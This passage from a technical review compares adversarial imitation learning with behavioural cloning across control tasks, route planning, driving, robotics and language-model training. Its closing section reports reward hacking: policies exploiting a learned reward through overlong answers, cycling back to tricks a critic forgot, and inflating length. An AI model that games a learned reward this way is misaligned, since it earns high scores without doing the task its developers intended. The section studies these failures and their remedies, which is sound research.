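### Tests on eight tasks

Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight DeepMind Control tasks, including hopping and swinging up a pole. They trained each method on 10 or 20 demonstrations, depending on the task, with three random seeds. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as other cloning-based and adversarial methods, including IQ-Learn, FILTER and HyPE, on all eight tasks. On four of them, it came close to the expert's performance with significantly fewer environment steps.

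This comparison is somewhat uneven. CoPT-AIL's policy and reward networks had 1,024 units per layer, while the settings listed for the competing adversarial methods used 256. One competing method, OLLIE, also ran without the additional dataset it normally relies on.

The ablation is more informative because it compares versions of the same method. Pretraining only the policy with cloning gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining, and it made training unstable on Cartpole Swingup and Finger Spin. Initialising the reward from the cloned policy as well made learning faster and steadier, most clearly on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. The critic still started untrained, which is another likely cause of forgetting, so a better initial reward can help even without a pretrained critic.

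Xu and colleagues also measured the reward error before dividing by K, expressed per time step, on six of the tasks.

| Task | Random reward | Cloned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 56.76 | 1.51 |
| Walker Run | 52.44 | 1.49 |
| Hopper Hop | 35.21 | 0.63 |
| Hopper Stand | 7.30 | 1.84 |
| Finger Spin | 27.66 | 1.93 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 2.69 | −10.77 |

If all rewards lay between 0 and 1, no entry could exceed 2. The random networks evidently produced much larger rewards, which helps explain why they can do more damage than the theory suggests.

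Cartpole Swingup is an exception, with a value of −10.77. A sum of two divergences cannot be negative, so this suggests that the expert did not fit the theory's assumption. DrQ-v2, which trained the experts, does not use an entropy bonus. Yet CoPT-AIL learned especially quickly on this task, so a smaller reward error cannot be the whole reason it works.

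## Use in robots, driving, route planning and language models

Few practical projects compare adversarial imitation with behavioural cloning on the same data. The best comparisons come from language models, where a trial needs only computing time. Projects with vehicles and robots better show how engineers combine the two methods.

### Route planning in Google Maps

Google Maps answers routing requests using rewards learned from its users' trips. People's choice of route reflects their preferences about traffic, hills, safety and scenery. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained the reward function on a road network with 200 million states, each representing a road segment.

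The training objective is the same min-max problem as in AIL, but the policy player can plan on a map instead of making trial trips. The simplest planner finds the single best route, which takes little compute but handles noisy human behaviour poorly. An entropy-regularised planner spreads its choices over many routes, which is more robust but takes much more compute. Barnes and colleagues' algorithm uses the entropy-regularised planner for the first few steps away from a demonstrated route and the single-route planner for the rest of the journey.

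Google learned a reward for route planning instead of a policy because the best turn depends on the destination, which makes the policies far more complex than the reward that leads to them. Suppose each road segment offers three turns. A table of rewards then needs 600 million entries, while a table of policies for every destination needs 120 quadrillion. Google can also calculate the rewards in advance and store them, so that an ordinary graph search answers each request quickly.

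The highest-reward route exactly matched the route people drove in 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that used predicted travel time plus manually designed penalties. Average overlap with the driven route rose less, from 69% to 72%. In a smaller set of cities, replacing a linear reward with a richer one that included a neural network raised accuracy from 45.5% to 50.3%. With the same rich reward, an older inverse-reinforcement-learning algorithm was only 0.2 points behind the new one, so the reward class mattered more than the algorithm.

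Barnes and colleagues compared several ways of learning a reward but did not test cloning, so the results do not show that cloning would have done worse. The recorded travellers also had navigation switched on, so their routes may partly reflect the app's earlier suggestions.

### Driving and robot control

Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, combined behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation to train a planner for Waymo's self-driving cars, using demonstrations from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The cloning part of the loss compares the planner's actions with the expert's in recorded situations. The adversarial part, a model-based version of GAIL, also trains the planner in situations that its own actions lead to.

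Mixing the two losses was important, and the best planner performed nearly as well as the expert. It could also follow routes that were not in the recordings. The tests ran in simulation, with software controlling the other road users, so they do not show how the planner would drive on real streets.

Adversarial imitation can also model the other drivers. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) trained several variants of GAIL on recordings of real highway traffic to reproduce how people drive, in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL has no built-in knowledge of driving, so one variant adds some to the learned reward.

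Robot researchers now often clone with diffusion or flow-matching models, which can represent several different good actions in the same state. This improves the fit to the demonstrations but does not remove distribution shift. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, therefore use a flow-matching model as a teacher for a smaller policy network. The teacher does two things:

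- It measures how badly each state-action pair fits the expert's data and how badly it fits the learner's data. The reward is the second number minus the first, divided by 0.1. A pair with misfits of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore earns a reward of 1.
- It suggests an action in every state that the learner visits, and the learner pays a penalty for the squared difference between its own action and the suggestion.

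The second part resembles DAgger, except that the teacher is itself learned from the demonstrations and can be wrong. On six benchmarks for navigation, manipulation and locomotion, the combination beat strong baselines and performed much better when demonstrations were noisy or scarce. Neither part alone did as well. This is also research rather than a deployed system. The learner trains with PPO, which mostly discards old data, so training on a physical robot could take a great many trials.

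### Supervised fine-tuning as cloning

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning of an expert's answers. The environment only appends each token the model chooses. In an example from Sun and van der Schaar, "The color of the sky" always becomes "The color of the sky is" when the model chooses "is". During fine-tuning, the model continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own. Language researchers call the resulting distribution shift exposure bias.

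A language model only has to write an answer for each trial, though this can take longer than the training update that follows. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, timed behavioural cloning and GAIL on language models of several sizes. On their largest T5 model, a cloning update took 1.0 seconds, while a GAIL update took 1.4 seconds, plus 1.8 seconds to generate a batch of text. GAIL's updates also used larger batches because they included the generated text.

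The usual argument that trials teach a learner to recover from mistakes is weaker for language models. A robot that drifts off course can often return to a state the expert visited, but a model that only appends tokens cannot remove a bad one. The adversarial objective and maximum likelihood can also coincide when transitions are deterministic, as explained earlier. Any advantage of AIL must therefore come from the choice of reward class or from how training works in practice.

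Wulfmeier and colleagues compared cloning, GAIL and IQ-Learn on summarisation, mathematics and translation, although not every method on every task. They rewrote the loss of IQ-Learn for each token as

−log π(a | s) + λ · [V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ · V(s′)]².

The first term is the cloning loss. The expression in square brackets is, up to scale, the reward implied by IQ-Learn's formulas, so λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary cloning. Most of the experiments trained IQ-Learn on demonstrations alone.

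IQ-Learn brought small improvements over cloning in task performance and larger ones in the diversity of answers. Its advantage was greater with small datasets and long answers. On the smallest set of summaries, cloning overfitted and got worse during training, while IQ-Learn did not. Adding an entropy bonus to cloning did not fix the problem.

GAIL, the adversarial method, was harder to use. It worked on the T5 models only when training started from a cloned model and the loss included a cloning term, and it was very difficult to stabilise on the PaLM 2 models. Adding newly generated text to IQ-Learn's training made the answers more diverse but barely improved accuracy in mathematics. Most of the improvement in task performance therefore did not require adversarial training or newly generated text.

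### An adversarial training loop step by step

Later work has made the adversarial game more stable. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use it to train a small student model on text from a larger teacher model whose internal probabilities are inaccessible. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, in other words cloning with the teacher as the expert. *SODA* (2026), a more recent paper on the same problem, still describes this as the dominant approach. The adversarial alternative, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), works as follows:

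1. Collect one teacher answer for each prompt. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts and GPT-5-Chat as the teacher.
2. Prepare both players. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. The discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output for a score, learns to score teacher answers above student answers.
3. Let the student write eight answers to a prompt. The discriminator gives each complete answer a score D.
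4. Subtract the average of the eight scores from each one and divide by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Update the discriminator to reduce −log σ(D_teacher − D_student), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This loss is 0.69 when the teacher's answer and the student's have the same score, and 0.31 when the teacher's is one point ahead.
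6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for two more passes through the prompts.

The teacher answers each prompt only once, so this is adversarial imitation learning rather than a method like DAgger, which keeps querying the expert. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

The preparation in step 2 matters for both the student and the discriminator. On the main test, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full procedure and 49.7 without its own fine-tuning. With an unprepared discriminator it scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from supervised fine-tuning. In the previous section's simulated control tasks, a cloned policy also helped little without a good starting reward.

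*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies step 4, the conversion of scores into advantages, as the main remaining challenge. Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the problem. Eight answers whose scores differ by hundredths of a point can get the same advantages as eight whose scores differ by whole points, so small errors in the discriminator can have a large effect when the answers are about equally good.

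### Chat models: GAD against supervised fine-tuning

The table shows results on 500 chat prompts that were not in the training data. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the answers. The teacher scored 51.7 and wrote 329 tokens per answer on average.

| Student | Score before training | Score after fine-tuning | Score after GAD | Tokens after fine-tuning | Tokens after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
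| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student model. On three sets of prompts from other sources, fine-tuning improved the Qwen models very little or made them slightly worse, while GAD improved them all. Human judges also preferred GAD in most comparisons.

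The fine-tuned students shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD students did, yet scored lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning copies the teacher's local phrasing, while GAD captures its overall style. Their small simulation also suggests that a student too simple to reproduce all of the teacher's behaviour spreads its probability thinly over all of it when trained by cloning, but concentrates on the parts it can reproduce when trained adversarially.

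Answer length makes the chat results harder to interpret. GAD's answers were longer than the fine-tuned model's in every row, and both its lead and the difference in length were largest for the Qwen models. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. The largest student scored higher than its teacher, so the score does not measure imitation alone. Human judges may also prefer more detailed answers.

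### Learning to reason from answers alone

Demonstrations often contain an expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. If a model reasons before it answers, maximum likelihood training requires summing the probability of the expert's answer over every possible chain of reasoning, which is impractical. An adversarial reward can score the final answer regardless of the reasoning before it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses this idea in a method called RARO.

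A single language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reasons about the expert's answer and the policy's, then either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure of its choice. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.

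Once the policy matches the expert, any discriminator that must choose between them can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes random. RARO addresses this by allowing its critic to declare a tie. The critic settled on a tie in about 70% of cases.

The next table compares RARO with supervised methods on the same questions. For the fourth column, the untrained model wrote an explanation for each expert answer and was then fine-tuned on both. The last column shows reinforcement learning with an answer-checking program, which RARO does not have. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. All figures are percentages, and the poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human original.

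| Task and model size | Untrained | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned with explanations | RARO | With a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.3 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
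| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO did better than both kinds of fine-tuning on every task, and on Countdown it came close to training with the true reward. But it used more computation to answer each question. The model fine-tuned on answers replied directly, while RARO could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, below the fine-tuned model, and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. Its advantage therefore came from learning to use the extra text. For example, it tried one combination and, when the result was too high, tried another, which let it recover from a mistake without deleting any tokens.

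A stronger cloning baseline would have used good examples of reasoning. The DeepMath dataset includes some, but Cai and colleagues left them out for every method because RARO was not designed to use them. The results show how an adversarial method performs without these examples, but don't establish that it would beat cloning trained on them.

Training with RARO also took more computation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RARO ran on 32 graphics processors and fine-tuning on eight. Each RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a checking program, and RARO needed more steps because the critic had to learn its task first.

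### Why a learned reward might help

It is not obvious that a learned reward should help with language. Passing a dataset through a reward model cannot add information to it, and sampling new text from the policy cannot either if that text is scored only by a reward learned from the same dataset.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate this puzzle mainly with preference data, pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The counterpart of cloning here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The alternative is to learn a reward from the pairs first, then use it to train the policy on its own answers.

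The two routes provably lead to the same policy if every available reward is the sum of some policy's log-probabilities over an answer, every policy defines such a reward, and the optimisation is exact.

A related theorem covers a method that learns from demonstrations by raising the log-probability of the expert's answers and lowering that of the model's own samples. The lowering has no effect on average, because any change that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely, and these effects cancel when we weight each answer by how often the model produces it. The method is then the same as supervised fine-tuning, except for sampling noise.

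Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes by training models to summarise internet posts, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the best and worst according to the learned reward became a new training pair. The online version clearly performed better, and it even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same preferences. The table lists four possible explanations for the difference and the result of testing each one.

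| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Use the same penalty for both versions | Online training still won |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly triple the prompts for online training | Almost no improvement |
| Rewards can make use of more varied data | Train on summaries from a single model | Online training still helped |
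| Rewards generalise better to unfamiliar text | Compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar summaries | Rewards did better on both, so the cause remains unclear |

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The learned reward is then likely to be simple, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. This extends the earlier argument about small reward classes to the case where the reward and the policy use networks of the same size.

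If online training helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one, it should stop helping when the two are equally hard. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In another, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human version, and a model that knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in that test. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also almost as good at picking summaries as larger ones, which fits the same explanation.

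These tests support the explanation but do not prove it. Two-word summaries leave little room for one model to write better than another. A ROUGE-L reward is hard to learn, and a badly learned reward would help little under the rival explanations too. The theory also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough data, but the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size tested. The paper suggests that even the full dataset was far too small for the advantage to disappear.

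Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, but their experiments do not test this. The RARO results fit the argument only partly. RARO's lead over the better form of fine-tuning was larger on Countdown, where checking an answer takes simple arithmetic, than on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. But with the largest model, RARO still led by nine points on DeepMath.

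### When the policy exploits the learned reward

A policy can earn a high learned reward with behaviour that the expert would never show, which researchers call reward hacking. Ye and colleagues deliberately produced reward hacking by training a discriminator on a fixed student, then freezing the discriminator while the student trained. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, around four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

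In adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator can keep comparing the policy's answers with the expert's. If the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward, the discriminator can learn that such answers are not typical of the expert, without any new human judgements. A reward model trained once on human preferences cannot be corrected this way.

But continual updates can cause the policy to cycle through the same tricks. This happened when Cai and colleagues trained the critic only on recent answers, and the policy returned to old tricks that the critic could no longer detect. After about 300 steps the critic's performance swung widely, and eventually it output a tie every time. Accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning.

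The same endless alternation occurred in the one-state game, where each new reward was based only on the latest policy. RARO uses a similar remedy, drawing half of the critic's examples from a buffer of all past answers. With this change, the game remained stable in mathematics, but the rewards still oscillated in poetry.

Milder exploitation is harder to detect. GAD's students wrote longer answers than their teacher, which a good imitator should not do. Ye and colleagues suggest that the students kept the answer lengths they had before training. This roughly fits the results on prompts from other sources, but not those on the main test, where the 14-billion-parameter student's average answer grew from 322 tokens before training to 439 afterwards. The discriminator may have scored longer answers too highly.

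Learned rewards also vary in how well they track quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the rewards learned by IQ-Learn and standard measures of success, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summary quality but only 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. A policy trained to maximise the mathematics reward could easily earn more of it without solving more problems.

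Most of the systems in this section therefore also limit how far the learned reward can move the policy. GAD and RARO penalise divergence from a reference model, and the Waymo planner uses a cloning loss. Wan and colleagues use suggested actions for the same purpose, because their learned reward can be unreliable far from the demonstrations.

The language models that score chat answers and poems can also be misled, because they are learned judges. The Countdown and DeepMath results are more trustworthy in this respect because a program checked whether each final answer was correct.
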